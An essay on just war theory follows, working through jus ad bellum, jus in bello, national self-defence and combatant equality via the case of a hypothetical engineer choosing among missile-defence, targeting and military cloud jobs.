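# Just war theory and engineers who support national defence but doubt their state's wars

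## The engineer's question and the basic rules of just war

Just war theory is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when a political community may go to war and how it may fight. Its defenders hold that some wars are just and that every war has moral limits. They disagree with pacifists, who reject war even as a means to a good end, and with realists, who think moral judgments don't apply to war. The tradition is old, with contributions from Augustine, Thomas Aquinas and Hugo Grotius, and much of the present debate starts from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977).

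This literature is usually about rulers and soldiers, but armies also depend on many other people. Seth Lazar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, cites a figure that as much as a quarter of the population in modern industrial countries works in war-related industries. Some of these workers are engineers who have doubts about their state's wars.

Ruth is a hypothetical software engineer whose country has a hostile neighbour that has attacked it before. She is sure her country needs a military that can repel another attack, but she is much less sure about the war it is now fighting in a different country. The government says it is fighting to prevent a future threat. Ruth suspects the war is more about territory, and she has read reports of air strikes that killed large numbers of civilians. She could be wrong about any of this.

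Three firms offer Ruth a job in the same month. The first makes missile defences and wants her to work on the software that tracks incoming missiles and guides interceptors to them. The second makes a targeting system that sorts surveillance data and proposes places to strike. The air force uses it every day in the current war. The third sells a general-purpose cloud service with an AI model on top to all the armed forces, as well as to hospitals and banks. The forces use it to manage payroll and spare parts, and also to read intercepted messages. If Ruth worked there, she could not tell which of these uses her work had improved.

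### Four answers that are easy to confuse

Asking whether Ruth "should" take one of these jobs blurs four different answers:

- She must help: refusing would be wrong.
- She may help: accepting would not be wrong.
- She may abstain: refusing would not be wrong.
- She must abstain: accepting would be wrong.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, studies the relations between such answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists five statuses an act can have: obligatory, permissible, impermissible, omissible and optional. "Omissible" means that one may leave the act undone, and the entry notes that people widely ignore this status. If O stands for "it is obligatory that", h for "Ruth helps" and ¬ for "not", then "she must help" is O(h), "she may help" is ¬O(¬h), "she may abstain" is ¬O(h) and "she must abstain" is O(¬h). So "she may abstain" is the denial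 of "she must help", and "she may help" is the denial of "she must abstain". The two "may" answers can both be true, in which case the job is optional. Except in tragic cases where every choice is wrong, each job is therefore obligatory, optional or forbidden for her.

Arguments about military work often confuse what an engineer may do with what she must do. A recruiter shows that missile defence saves lives and concludes that Ruth owes it her labour. At most he has shown that she may help, since there is plenty of good work that nobody in particular has to do. A colleague argues that Ruth would do no wrong by turning down the targeting job, and infers that whoever takes it does wrong. That doesn't follow either. Defeating the arguments that she must help is enough to show that she may decline, but showing that she must decline requires showing that doing the work is itself wrong, which is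 much harder. Ruth also doesn't have to give all three firms the same reply, though whether such selective refusal (declining particular wars or uses while accepting others) is coherent is a further question.

"A right to abstain" is ambiguous too. It can mean that Ruth does nothing wrong by refusing, or that she has a claim against others, chiefly the state and her employer, not to be punished for refusing. She could have either without the other. A conscript who refuses to take part in a massacre does nothing wrong and may still go to prison. And a government might have good reason not to punish conscientious refusers even when they are mistaken, because jailing people for their convictions is itself harmful. Jonathan Parry's *War and Moral Consistency* uses the case of diplomats to draw a similar distinction between immunity and permission. States exempt foreign diplomats from prosecution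 because this helps governments deal with each other, but the exemption doesn't make it morally permissible for diplomats to commit crimes.

What is legal can also differ from what is right, even when the law is sensible. In *Just War Theory* (2017), Lazar imagines a society so violent that the only way to limit killings is to legalise every assault short of murder. People there might well agree to keep that law, but it would not settle whether any of them should assault somebody. If the targeting firm's lawyers tell Ruth that its contract is lawful, that is useful to know, but it doesn't answer her moral question.

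### Whether to fight: jus ad bellum

Jus ad bellum is the Latin name for the conditions under which going to war is justified. Textbooks usually list six, and a war that fails one or more of them is unjust. *Can going to war ever be ethically justified?*, a training tool for teams that develop AI for Britain's Ministry of Defence, lists the same six.

- Just cause: the war must aim to prevent or correct a serious enough wrong, and the standard case is armed attack. In 1991 a coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded.
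- Legitimate authority: whoever takes the community to war must have the standing to do so. A parliament that votes for war under its constitution has it. A general who sends his division across the border on his own initiative does not.
- Right intention: the government must really be pursuing the just cause. A state that uses a border raid as its excuse to annex a province it has long wanted fails here.
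- Reasonable prospects of success: it is wrong to spend lives on a war that will change nothing. Success need not mean victory, though. Finland could not beat the Soviet Union in 1939, but the training tool's judgment is that it almost certainly got better terms by fighting than it would have by giving in.
- Proportionality: the harm the war does must not be excessive for the good it secures. Invading a country because its coastguard seized a fishing boat would fail, even if the boat had every right to be there.
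- Last resort, or necessity: no less harmful means would achieve the same end. Walzer thinks the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was unnecessary, because an embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones were already preventing both weapons development and mass murder.

Proportionality and necessity are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them with an example. If someone is trying to kill me, killing her is proportionate, but if I could stop her by knocking her out, killing her is unnecessary and therefore wrong. We judge proportionality by comparing the use of force with doing nothing about the threat, and necessity by comparing it with the other ways of dealing with the threat.

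Nobody knows the results in advance, so both comparisons have to use expected harm, which is the sum of the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. If there is a one in five chance that a neighbour will launch an attack that would kill 40,000 people, the expected threat is 8,000 deaths. A war that was certain to remove the threat but expected to kill 10,000 people would be disproportionate on a bare count of deaths. A war expected to kill 5,000 would be proportionate, but still unnecessary if a blockade expected to kill 500 would remove the threat just as surely. Few just war theorists give all deaths equal weight. The weight may depend, for instance, on whether the dead were responsible for the threat and whether the attacker intended to kill them or merely foresaw their deaths.

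Lazar objects to using the six conditions as a checklist. In his view, only proportionality and necessity are strictly required, and the other four matter because they help determine whether those two are met. A war with poor odds might still be a country's least bad option. If Ruth could show that her government was fighting for territory, the checklist would make the war unjust on that ground alone. Lazar thinks right intention may not matter at all, and that if it does, its absence is one reason among others against fighting. On his account, she would have a stronger case if she could show that the threat was slight or that diplomacy would have dealt with it.

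### How to fight: jus in bello

Jus in bello is the set of rules on how a war may be fought, whoever started it. There are three.

- Discrimination: only combatants may be deliberately attacked. Soldiers may shell an artillery battery; they may not shell a market to frighten the town.
- Proportionality: the harm an attack does to civilians as a side effect must not be excessive for the military advantage it brings. Bringing down a block of flats to kill one sentry on the roof breaks this rule.
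- Necessity: of the feasible ways to reach a military goal, the attacker must choose the least harmful. If bombing a bridge at three in the morning would work as well as bombing it at rush hour, the pilots must go at three.

Proportionality and necessity are requirements of both jus ad bellum and jus in bello, but the alternatives to weigh are different. For jus ad bellum, the alternative is not fighting the war at all. For jus in bello, it is not carrying out a particular attack, or carrying it out some other way.

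Ruth doubts both the war's cause and the way it is fought, and the two doubts affect her choice differently. If the targeting system marks buildings as military on weak evidence, that is a failure of discrimination, and a good engineer inside the firm might be able to reduce it. But her code can't give the war a just cause if it lacks one.

### Good wars fought badly and bad wars fought well

"War is always judged twice," Walzer writes, once for the state's reasons for fighting and once for the means it uses. He holds that the two judgments are logically independent, so an army can fight a just war unjustly or an unjust war justly.

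Walzer's paradigm of a just war is the one Poland, France and Britain fought from 1939 to resist Germany's armed aggression. During that war, the British air force deliberately bombed the residential districts of German cities. His example of the reverse, a soldier fighting justly in an unjust war, is Erwin Rommel, one of Hitler's generals. In October 1942 Hitler ordered his forces to kill at once any enemy soldier found behind the German line. Rommel's biographers say he burned the order. Walzer concludes that Rommel fought a bad war well, morally as well as militarily, and that it would be odd to praise him for sparing prisoners if everything else he did as a soldier were simply murder.

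That last step is contentious. Frowe (2021) notes in *The ethics of war* that philosophers dispute whether people fighting an unjustified war can satisfy the in bello rules at all. Bad conduct can also undermine a just cause, as the British training tool warns. One way is through proportionality, since every civilian an army kills needlessly adds to the harm that the war's good results must outweigh. So even if Ruth came to accept her government's reasons for fighting, the reports of air strikes would still matter, and enough such strikes could make a war with a good cause do more harm than the cause is worth.

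### Between realism and pacifism

A realist would tell Ruth that her worry is about nothing real. The classic statement of this view is in the Greek historian Thucydides, who has two Athenian generals explain to the magistrates of the small island of Melos why it must submit. The generals want no fine words about justice. They say the strong "exact as much as they can" and the weak take what terms they can get. Melos refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men of military age and enslaved the women and children.

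Walzer replies that the generals were describing as inevitable something that Athenians had decided. No record survives of the debate over Melos, but Thucydides reports one from some years earlier, about the rebel city of Mytilene. The Athenian assembly voted to kill all the city's men, had second thoughts overnight, and revoked the decree the next day. People who can change their minds in this way are making a choice, and others can ask whether it is the right one. Walzer also argues that "unjust" means more than that the speaker dislikes a war. Anyone who calls a war unjust has to produce particular kinds of evidence, for instance about who attacked whom, and the evidence may not support the charge. Ruth's suspicion about territory can be tested in the same way.

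Pacifism is the more serious challenge, as Lazar says. Parry presents it as a conflict between three claims: ordinary morality very strictly limits killing and maiming, war is killing and maiming on a huge scale, and some wars are morally justified. Pacifists say these cannot all be true and reject the third. Just war theorists try to keep all three. Some argue that war is a special activity with more permissive rules. Others argue that the accepted justifications for killing, such as self-defence and the defence of others, also cover some wars.

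Pacifists differ in how much they rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* describes absolute pacifism as the view that war and violence are always wrong. It cites the philosopher Michael Allen Fox, who accepts that this rules out even military action to protect people from systematic abuses of their rights. Contingent pacifists hold only that war as states now practise it is unlikely to be just. Ruth is neither kind of pacifist. She wants the interceptors to work, and in some other war she might build the targeting system without much hesitation. Fiala (2014) points out in *Contingent Pacifism and Contingently Pacifist Conclusions* that someone who merely thinks a particular war ought not to be fought is not, properly speaking, a pacifist.

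Just war theory has two main schools. Traditionalists, as Lazar describes them, look for moral foundations for something close to the existing laws of war. They hold that states may fight to defend themselves or others and to stop the worst atrocities, that civilians are never legitimate targets, and that soldiers on both sides may kill each other, whichever side is in the right. Revisionists hold that the same moral principles govern killing in war and other killing, so a war's injustice bears on whether those who fight it act rightly. Most revisionists would leave the laws of war largely unchanged for practical reasons, but they deny that obeying those laws is enough to put a soldier in the right. These are archetypes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War*, and most theorists are traditionalist on some points and revisionist on others.

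## What the right of self-defence permits a nation to do

If someone attacks Ruth in the street, she may fight back. Most people think a country under attack may fight back for much the same reason. That is why Ruth wants her country to have a military. But deriving a nation's right of self-defence from a person's is harder than it looks, and which wars the right covers depends on how one derives it.

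### Two justifications for killing

Jonathan Parry's *War and Moral Consistency* describes two cases about a boulder. In one, Benny and Sammy have pushed it down a hill to kill five innocent people. Sally, who is walking by, can divert it onto another path, where it will kill one innocent person instead. Most people think she may divert it. She has a lesser-evil justification, which means that the good of saving five lives is great enough to override the one person's right not to be killed, even though that person has done nothing to lose it.

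Now suppose the boulder is rolling towards a single innocent person, and the other path leads to Benny and Sammy. Many people think Sally may divert it here as well, although she will kill two people to save one. The number of lives saved can't explain this, but Parry argues that Benny and Sammy's responsibility for the threat does. Because they are responsible, they have no complaint if they are harmed to stop it. They are liable to be killed, which means they have lost their right not to be killed through their own conduct.

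Jeff McMahan argues in *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?* that each justification for harming people has its own test of proportionality. Narrow proportionality limits what defenders may do to people who are liable to some harm. A pickpocket is liable to some force, perhaps a shove, but not to death, so killing him to save a wallet fails this test. Wide proportionality concerns harm to people who aren't liable to it, such as a family living beside an ammunition depot. A war of defence normally has to pass both tests, because the defenders kill enemy soldiers on purpose and bystanders as a side effect.

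An attacking soldier's liability to harm depends on how much harm he will otherwise do, how responsible he is for it, and what it takes to stop him. Many soldiers are barely out of school, believe what their government has told them, and will go to prison if they refuse to fight. McMahan thinks these excuses reduce the harm to which they are liable. *A Reply to McMahan* goes further, arguing that in ordinary wars many of the soldiers whom the other side intentionally kills are not liable to be killed, so killing them can be right only as the lesser evil.

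### Building a war out of single acts

Reductivists think a just war is a very large number of justified acts of individual defence happening together. A woman may defend herself against a raider. A neighbour who faces the same raider may join her, then a village may post sentries, and then a region may raise an army. The violence grows and becomes better coordinated, but on this view no new kind of permission appears. For the war to be just, everyone it harms must either be liable to that harm or have rights that a much greater good overrides.

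Exceptionalists deny that anyone can justify a war this way, because they think war has moral rules of its own. Augustine held that the commandment against killing binds private individuals, but not rulers whom God has appointed or subjects who kill on their orders. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described war as a relationship between states, not between the people in them. In Christopher Kutz's modern version of the idea, violence committed on behalf of a political collective falls under more permissive rules than other violence.

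If a hundred people have no right to kill the inhabitants of the next valley, it is hard to see how they could acquire one by forming an association and choosing a leader. McMahan, whom Parry quotes, calls this supposed change "moral alchemy". The inhabitants never agreed to the association, and human rights are supposed to protect people from outsiders as well as from their own rulers. The objection is serious, but reductivists still have to show that the permissions they accept would justify the wars most people think are just, and they have trouble with the standard case, defence against invasion.

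### An invader who wants only territory

Parry describes a thief who grabs Jimmy's wallet and runs. Jimmy can get it back only by shooting him. In another case, Tim starts letting the air out of Jimmy's tyres to stop him driving to the polling station to vote. Jimmy can get there in time only if he shoots Tim. Jimmy has a right to his wallet and a right to vote, but it seems wrong for him to kill for either. Philosophers say that lethal defence is proportionate only when vital interests are at stake, such as those in not being killed, maimed, raped or enslaved.

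An army might cross a border to annex a province, take over some mines or install a friendlier government, and hurt nobody who doesn't resist. It then seems to threaten only people's property and votes. If one person may not kill to protect their own property or vote, it is unclear how their country may kill thousands of people to protect everyone's.

McMahan calls this lesser aggression, by which he means wrongful aggression that does not aim to kill or seriously injure anyone, though the aggressor will use violence if he has to. His main example is the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina's rulers wanted sovereignty over the islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants. McMahan thinks the Argentine forces would not have physically harmed anyone if nobody had opposed the landing. Britain fought, and 650 Argentine combatants died. McMahan thinks killing that many may have been proportionate, but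 killing 100,000 to keep the islands British would not have been. If so, the deaths of aggressors count in judging whether a defensive war is proportionate, even though their side started it.

International law is more permissive than this. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and McMahan notes that the law sets no proportionality limit on going to war in response, however minor the attack.

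### Rodin's chocolate factory

David Rodin, in *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, argues that the right to fight for a state's independence doesn't exist. He begins with Cadbury, the British chocolate maker. Quakers founded the company in 1824, built a model village for its workers and gave it a distinctive character. Its employees still cherished that character when the American food company Kraft took it over in 2010. Within a day the chairman, chief executive and chief financial officer had left. Kraft closed a historic factory, cutting 400 jobs, despite its assurances that it would not.

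Walzer's account of why states may fight, which is the usual one, appeals to the value of a common life that people have built together and want to hand on. Cadbury's employees had such a life too, and many people wanted to save the company, but nobody suggested killing anyone to do it. Rodin asks why, if this kind of value can justify killing, it justifies none in Cadbury's case.

Rodin considers several possible differences between Kraft's takeover of Cadbury and an invasion. The takeover was legal, but if Kraft had used fraud, it would still have been wrong for Cadbury to kill one of Kraft's officers, even if nothing else could have stopped the takeover. Cadbury was not a democracy, but neither was Poland when Germany invaded it. The British retailer John Lewis, which its employees own and govern, has no right to armed defence either. Rodin concludes that a self-governing community has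 real value, but not enough to justify lethal force.

The comparison is weakest on exit. An employee who hates the new owners can resign, and she will still have the courts, the police and a vote. Lang (2005), reviewing Rodin's earlier book *War and Self-Defense*, argues that the ordinary ethics of self-defence may require a victim to retreat if she can do so safely, but the citizens of an invaded state have nowhere to retreat to. Rodin himself accepts that no other institution has powers like the state's, including the power to imprison and conscript people. Citizens therefore have a much stronger interest in who controls the state than employees have in who owns their firm, though this doesn't by itself show that the interest justifies killing.

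Rodin, who is not a pacifist, thinks people may organise and kill in defence against what he calls genocidal aggression. He uses the term broadly, for any attack that threatens the vital interests of a large part of a population, including one that drives people permanently from their homes or leaves them without a functioning state. He thinks defensive war lacks a justification only against political aggression, which aims at land, resources or control, and he wants other ways to deter and deflect it.

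### Your territory or your life

An obvious reply is that an invading army is more like a mugger than a thief, because it threatens the lives of those who resist. Parry's mugger demands Jimmy's wallet at gunpoint and will kill him if he refuses. Invaders likewise say they have come for the mines and will shoot anyone who gets in the way.

The escalation argument relies on this fact. Jimmy may surely push the mugger away. When the mugger then tries to kill him, Jimmy may kill in self-defence. A nation could likewise form a human chain around the mines and return fire when the soldiers shoot. If it knows the soldiers will shoot, the argument goes, it should not have to wait.

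Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, replies that this reasoning is circular. Suppose the invaders cross the border on Monday, threatening only to take political control. On Tuesday the defenders open fire, and on Wednesday the invaders shoot back. The defenders want to cite Wednesday's danger to their lives as their reason for killing on Tuesday. But that danger arises only if they open fire on Tuesday. If opening fire is wrong, they ought not to do it, and there will be no danger to avert. So the danger can count in their favour only if Tuesday's attack was already justified, which is what they were trying to prove. Lazar gives the example of a man insulting a woman. She knows that he will fight for his life if she tries to kill him, but she can't give that as her reason for killing him.

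Gradual escalation does little to justify killing invaders who don't initially threaten lives. Suppose a man is about to pinch you, so you try to pinch him first. He then tries to punch you, you respond with something worse, and after enough rounds you are permitted to kill him, ultimately to avoid a pinch. Lazar thinks an argument with that result proves too much. At most, he says, it justifies killing only after the defenders have resisted without violence and the invaders have started threatening lives.

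Rodin thinks conditional threats can make even peaceful resistance wrong. Suppose a violent colleague is obsessed with his receding hair and keeps an automatic weapon in his desk. If you tease him about it and he shoots several people, he bears most of the responsibility, but you knew what would happen and should have kept quiet. In the same way, a government that resists political aggression can foresee that the invader will kill some of the government's citizens, to whom it owes special care. Rodin compares this to having an armed man occupy your house, eat your food and make your family work for him. You could throw him out, but one of your children would probably die. Rodin suspects most people would think it wrong to resist.

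The example is powerful because a child is in danger, but many of a nation's citizens are adults who may want to fight and accept the risk. McMahan thinks a government should therefore discount the expected harm to its own people in proportion to popular support for the war. It can't discount that harm to nothing, since some citizens would rather submit and children can't consent. This is a sensible middle position, and it explains why a nation could be wrong to resist an invasion that almost nobody minds, though not one that its people hate.

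Conditional threats support defence better if the threat is itself a wrong. Someone who is ready to kill you for your wallet has already put you in danger and shown contempt for your life, whether or not you resist. McMahan finds it plausible that a woman may shoot an armed mugger in the leg to keep a purse with $10 in it, though she may not shoot a thief who snatches it from a café table. The threat makes the mugger liable to more harm than the thief, but not to being killed over $10. Parry suggests that such a threat, combined with the loss of something much weightier such as political independence, might justify killing. This argument isn't circular, because the invader has already wronged his victims before anyone fires. Lazar grants that a nation may probably kill invaders who cross the border threatening to kill all who resist. His objection applies mainly to invaders who issue no such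 threat and fight only to protect themselves.

A nation may also have reason to doubt an invader's promise to be peaceful if no one resists. In *Against the Odds*, Lang (2024) discusses Russia's invasion of Ukraine and imagines a man who announces that he is moving into your house, will kill you if you object, and will otherwise be a peaceful housemate. His readiness to kill you is good evidence that he won't be peaceful, and once he is inside you will find it harder to resist. McMahan agrees that victims may treat an invasion as major aggression if there is a serious risk that it will become that, but he doesn't think the risk is always serious. Argentina's generals, for example, had no reason to start oppressing the Falkland Islanders in front of the whole world.

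### What political independence is worth

The remaining reply is that independence is a vital interest. Jimmy's case is about one man losing one vote, but Lang points out that Ukraine faced the loss of political independence for roughly 40 million people. He thinks it would be right to kill a single saboteur if the alternative were the permanent abolition of democracy. Parry reports a similar argument by Mattias Iser, that Tim violates a right the law still recognises, whereas a conqueror may set up a legal order in which Jimmy has no such right. Living under that order for decades is a much worse injury than missing an election.

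Multiplying a small loss to each citizen by the number of citizens is not enough to justify a defensive war, because the deaths in the war add up as well. Lazar also objects that this sum would give large countries more extensive rights than small ones. In a dispute over the same territory, 1.2 billion Indians could justify killing more people than 200 million Pakistanis could, which is absurd.

McMahan counts the harm more carefully. Suppose a soldier is liable to a harm x, which is less than the harm of death, d. Killing him imposes an extra harm, y = d − x, for which he is not liable. If defenders have to kill n soldiers, liability justifies n × x of the total harm, and they must justify the remaining n × y as the lesser evil. If, to use invented numbers, death is a harm of 100 and each soldier is liable to 70, killing 650 soldiers leaves 19,500 units of harm for the good of the war to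 outweigh. Killing 100,000 leaves 3,000,000, while the good, the self-government of 1,800 islanders, is the same. The harm left to outweigh grows even faster if the invading force is larger, because each soldier then contributes less to the wrong and is liable to less. No one can measure these quantities, but the formula shows how a small defensive war could be right when a huge one for the same cause would be wrong.

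Deterrence gives states some further reason to resist lesser aggression, since there would be more of it if no state ever fought back. Nobody can say how much any particular war deters, and McMahan knows of no evidence that Britain's victory in the Falklands in 1982 stopped a later aggressor. Rodin gives deterrence almost no weight. Criminal law deters because an impartial authority punishes offenders fairly reliably, and no such authority exists between states. An aggressor who meets resistance may pick a weaker victim or come back with a stronger army.

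Lazar instead argues that if people are right to think that states may fight for their independence, reductivism must be missing something, perhaps a value that belongs to a political community as a whole rather than to its individual members. He admits that this idea is dangerous, since appeals to collective goods have helped to excuse some of the worst atrocities in history.

Neither Rodin's conclusion nor the law's seems right. The wrong of the threat, the seriousness of permanently losing self-government and the danger that the invader will go further can together justify resisting many real invasions. But these considerations vary from case to case, and so does the amount of killing they can justify. Parry raises a difficulty for every solution, which is that wars of defence also kill people who have threatened nobody. The wrong that defenders are preventing must therefore be grave enough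 to override those people's rights as well as to make the invaders liable to be killed.

### Defending other people

Sally was in no danger from the boulder, so the right to use force in defence includes defending others. A state may in principle help a neighbour under attack, or rescue people from their own government. The usual standard for rescue is very high, however. Hardly anyone thinks a country may invade another for cancelling an election, and *The Responsibility to Protect*, an influential 2001 report by an international commission, accepted intervention only in response to large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing.

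As Parry notes, this fits badly with the belief that a country may go to war over its own political rights. The difference could come from a self-serving bias that makes our own interests seem more important than other people's. Someone in Ruth's position can test for this bias by asking whether she would accept the same number of deaths to protect the independence of a country she has no connection with.

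A nation that defends another must also weigh the harm the aggressor will do to third parties in response. McMahan imagines that in 1991 Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and had sincerely threatened to destroy every town in Israel if anyone opposed his annexation of Kuwait. If nobody could have stopped him from carrying out the threat, it would have been wrong for American forces to liberate Kuwait, even though Saddam would have done the killing in Israel.

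### Threats that have not arrived or are already over

A pre-emptive attack aims to stop an assault that is about to happen, while a preventive attack aims to stop one that might come later. Many people think that only an imminent threat justifies force, but Lazar reports that most philosophers now treat imminence as a stand-in for confidence that the attack will come and that nothing milder will stop it. On this view, a country need not wait for missiles to be launched before using force.

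For the same reasons, preventive war is much harder to justify. Suppose a neighbour will attack in five years only if it finishes a new weapon, its leaders then decide to use it, and diplomacy fails in the meantime. If each step has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of an attack is one in eight, while the deaths in a preventive war are close to certain. The defenders also have five years to try something else. And as Lazar notes, the further off a threat is, the less responsibility the people they would have to kill now bear for it. A conscript guarding a half-built factory has done very little towards an attack that nobody has yet ordered. Ruth's government says it is fighting to prevent a future threat, so it needs evidence on all these points, and her country's past suffering at the hands of a hostile neighbour doesn't provide it.

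A reprisal has the opposite problem, since the attack it responds to is over. Bombing a barracks in return for last week's raid saves none of the raid's victims. If the bombing is justified because the people in the barracks deserve it, it is a punishment, and McMahan doubts that desert has any role in the morality of war. A reprisal meant to discourage the next raid is a preventive attack and raises the same questions about probability, alternatives and responsibility.

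Regime change also goes beyond defence, because driving an invader out already stops the invasion. To justify replacing the invader's government, defenders would have to show that it will attack again and that nothing less will prevent this, or that it is doing something terrible enough to its own people to warrant a rescue. A government can have sincere hopes for the country it invades and still be the aggressor. McMahan classes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as lesser aggression, because the Bush administration wanted to create a friendly democracy and secure access to oil, and did not aim to kill or enslave people.

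### What this means for Ruth's three offers

Someone who believes in national defence is committed to necessary and proportionate force against a wrongful threat. That belief doesn't commit her to her state's other wars, or even to every war against an invader, since some would kill too many people for what they would achieve.

The missile-defence job fits this belief best. An interceptor destroys a missile already in flight, so the threat is as imminent as a threat can be, and the defence itself harms nobody except through falling debris. Even Rodin could accept it when the missile is heading for a city, because people's lives are in direct danger. This remains true if Ruth's country is fighting an unjust war elsewhere, since the people in the city have not lost their right to live. The case is less clear if the missile is heading for an airfield that sends bombers to that war, because the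 threat may then not be wrongful. The right of self-defence gives Ruth a good argument that she may take this job.

If an army crossed the border to kill or expel the population, the targeting system would help the air force find it, and the argument from self-defence would cover that use. But today the system picks targets in a war that is preventive by the government's own account. If Ruth's suspicion about territory is correct, her own country is the lesser aggressor, and the people it is bombing are the ones with a claim to defend themselves. To answer this, the firm's recruiter would have to show that the war meets the conditions for preventive force, not just that the country has enemies.

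Self-defence justifies particular uses of force rather than products, so there is no single answer about whether it justifies the cloud service. Payroll and spare parts keep an army ready to repel an attack, but they also sustain the present war. An intercepted message may warn of a missile launch one day and help the army choose a building to bomb the next. Ruth could truthfully say that her work helped to defend the country, but not that it did nothing else.

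## Whether the duties of just war reach engineers

If Ruth's country is fighting an unjust war, its leaders did wrong in starting it, but it doesn't follow that everyone who serves in the war or helps equip it does wrong too. Philosophers have mostly debated this question about soldiers, and their views on engineers tend to depend on their views on soldiers.

### Soldiers on the wrong side

In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the king walks in disguise among his men the night before a battle and tells them that his cause is just. One soldier answers that this is more than they know. Another thinks they don't need to know, because if the cause is wrong, their obedience "wipes the crime of it out of us". McMahan notes in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006) that the second soldier is claiming more than an excuse. An excuse removes the blame for a wrong act, but this soldier thinks that fighting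 for a bad cause on the king's orders isn't wrong at all.

Walzer's version of this idea is the traditionalist doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill each other, which philosophers call the moral equality of combatants. Lazar reconstructs the argument for it in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*. A legitimate act of war must not violate the rights of its targets. Soldiers on both sides lose their right not to be killed by making themselves dangerous to others. Civilians are not dangerous, so they keep their rights. The argument is attractive because it explains why soldiers may shoot each other but no one else. Walzer adds that soldiers on opposite sides are much alike. Most trust their leaders, believe their country is in danger, or fight because they have to, and it is largely luck whether their war is just.

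McMahan replies that outside war nobody loses rights merely by being dangerous. If a malicious stranger attacks you and you fight back, you become a danger to him, but that doesn't give him a right to kill you. Soldiers who resist a wrongful invasion are in the same position. They have done nothing to lose their rights, so invaders who shoot only at soldiers are still killing innocent people.

Lazar finds the objection about proportionality most telling. Suppose an army shells a bridge to seize a province it has no right to, and the shells also kill three children. Their deaths could be proportionate only if taking the bridge did enough good to outweigh them. But taking the bridge is a step towards a wrong, so there is no good to weigh against the deaths. Since nearly all wars kill some bystanders, soldiers fighting for an unjust aim can't fight permissibly, even if they obey every rule about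 whom to target.

Defenders of equality have looked for something special about war that would answer these objections. One candidate is consent, since perhaps soldiers agree to be shot at, as boxers agree to be hit. McMahan answers that people who take up arms to resist an invasion have not agreed to that. Even if they had, an unjust war has other victims, such as the people who will live under the conqueror. Coercion doesn't answer the objections either, because if someone threatens to kill you unless you kill me, you may have an excuse, but you don't gain a right to kill me.

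A more serious defence is that institutions depend on their members' deference. A good army can't protect anyone if its members debate each order, just as a prison can't work if jailers release every convict they believe to be innocent. McMahan thinks this might justify a soldier in the Swedish army of 2006 in leaving the decision about war to his superiors. But jailers defer to courts, which follow impartial procedures designed to find out who is guilty, and few governments have anything comparable for deciding on war. Deference also harms the wrong people, because when a normally decent army fights an unjust war, its victims are foreigners it was never meant to serve.

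Soldiers may also not know that their war is unjust. McMahan accepts that reasonable ignorance can excuse some of them, but he thinks such ignorance is rarer than people suppose, because someone about to kill strangers ought to have good evidence that killing them is permissible. Ignorance also can't support the full doctrine, because the doctrine permits a soldier to fight even when he correctly believes that his war is unjust.

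*Just Cause, Liability, and the Moral Inequality of Combatants* (Lang 2012) discusses Uwe Steinhoff's arguments against McMahan. One of Steinhoff's two objections is that McMahan makes his conclusion true by definition, because he defines a just cause partly as one whose opponents are liable to attack. Lang thinks this objection is unfair, since the arguments about rights and proportionality don't depend on the definition.

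Steinhoff's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that armies with a just cause also kill innocent civilians as a side effect, and that those civilians may be defended. For example, an anti-aircraft gunner in an aggressor's army might see a bomber approaching a depot beside a school, when only he can save the children. McMahan points out that the gunner's side could save them by giving up the war. Steinhoff replies that one gunner can't surrender for a whole army. Lang grants this but notes that the gunner also can't avoid helping the unjust war, since each bomber he shoots down is one fewer to oppose it. Lang concludes that such soldiers may have an excuse but not a full justification. His answer is convincing for a rifleman at the front but weaker for someone who only shoots down missiles aimed at a city, because that work does much more to protect people than to advance the war.

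### The responsibility dilemma

In *Killing in War* (2009), McMahan argues that people are liable to be killed if they are morally responsible for an unjustified threat, and that being dangerous is not enough. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, illustrates how little responsibility this can require. A gunsmith legally sells a gun to a man who, unknown to her, plans to shoot his former boss. She isn't to blame for failing to guess his plan. But she sold the gun voluntarily, knowing that selling guns is risky, so on McMahan's account she bears some responsibility for the threat. If either she or the boss has to die, even this slight responsibility may make it fairer that she does, since the boss bears none.

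McMahan sets a low threshold for liability to attack because many soldiers in unjust wars are not much to blame. If only blameworthy soldiers were liable, defenders would have to find out which enemies had good excuses, and an artillery crew can't do that.

Lazar's responsibility dilemma is that a low bar for being liable to be killed exposes far too many civilians, while a high bar protects far too many soldiers. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft, and most of the crew cook, repair things or keep records. If a ship's cook contributes enough to be liable, it is hard to see why taxpayers don't, or a teacher whose mathematics lessons help a gunner aim. If taxpayers don't contribute enough, neither do the cook and many others in uniform, so defenders can't fight without intentionally killing people who still have a right not to be killed.

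Lazar gives an example of what the low bar could permit. A country under attack can win a conventional war, but 20,000 innocent people on its own side will die. Or it can bomb and destroy the aggressor's economic and political centres, which will kill 72,000 adults and 18,000 children there but none of its own people. If the adults are all liable, their deaths don't count against the bombing. The defenders then compare the deaths of 18,000 children with the deaths of 20,000 of their own people, and choose to bomb.

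In *Walking the Tightrope of Just War*, Strawser tries to defend McMahan's view. He argues that if a stranger runs at you with a knife, you have enough evidence to defend yourself without knowing everything about him, and that soldiers sometimes have enough evidence too. Most civilians, by contrast, contribute indirectly and can foresee that they will make almost no difference. It would also be very hard to show that killing them was necessary. This argument is plausible for voters, but less so for the chief designer of a guidance system, who knows what it is for and may make a considerable difference.

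Lazar himself responds by giving up the idea that a just war intentionally kills only people who are liable. He thinks many soldiers in unjust wars keep their right to life, but that killing them is less seriously wrong than killing civilians, partly because civilians are more defenceless and more likely to be innocent. This view does not restore the moral equality of combatants, which Lazar also rejects. The dilemma is about whom defenders may kill, so it does not make it permissible to fight for an unjust cause or to supply one.

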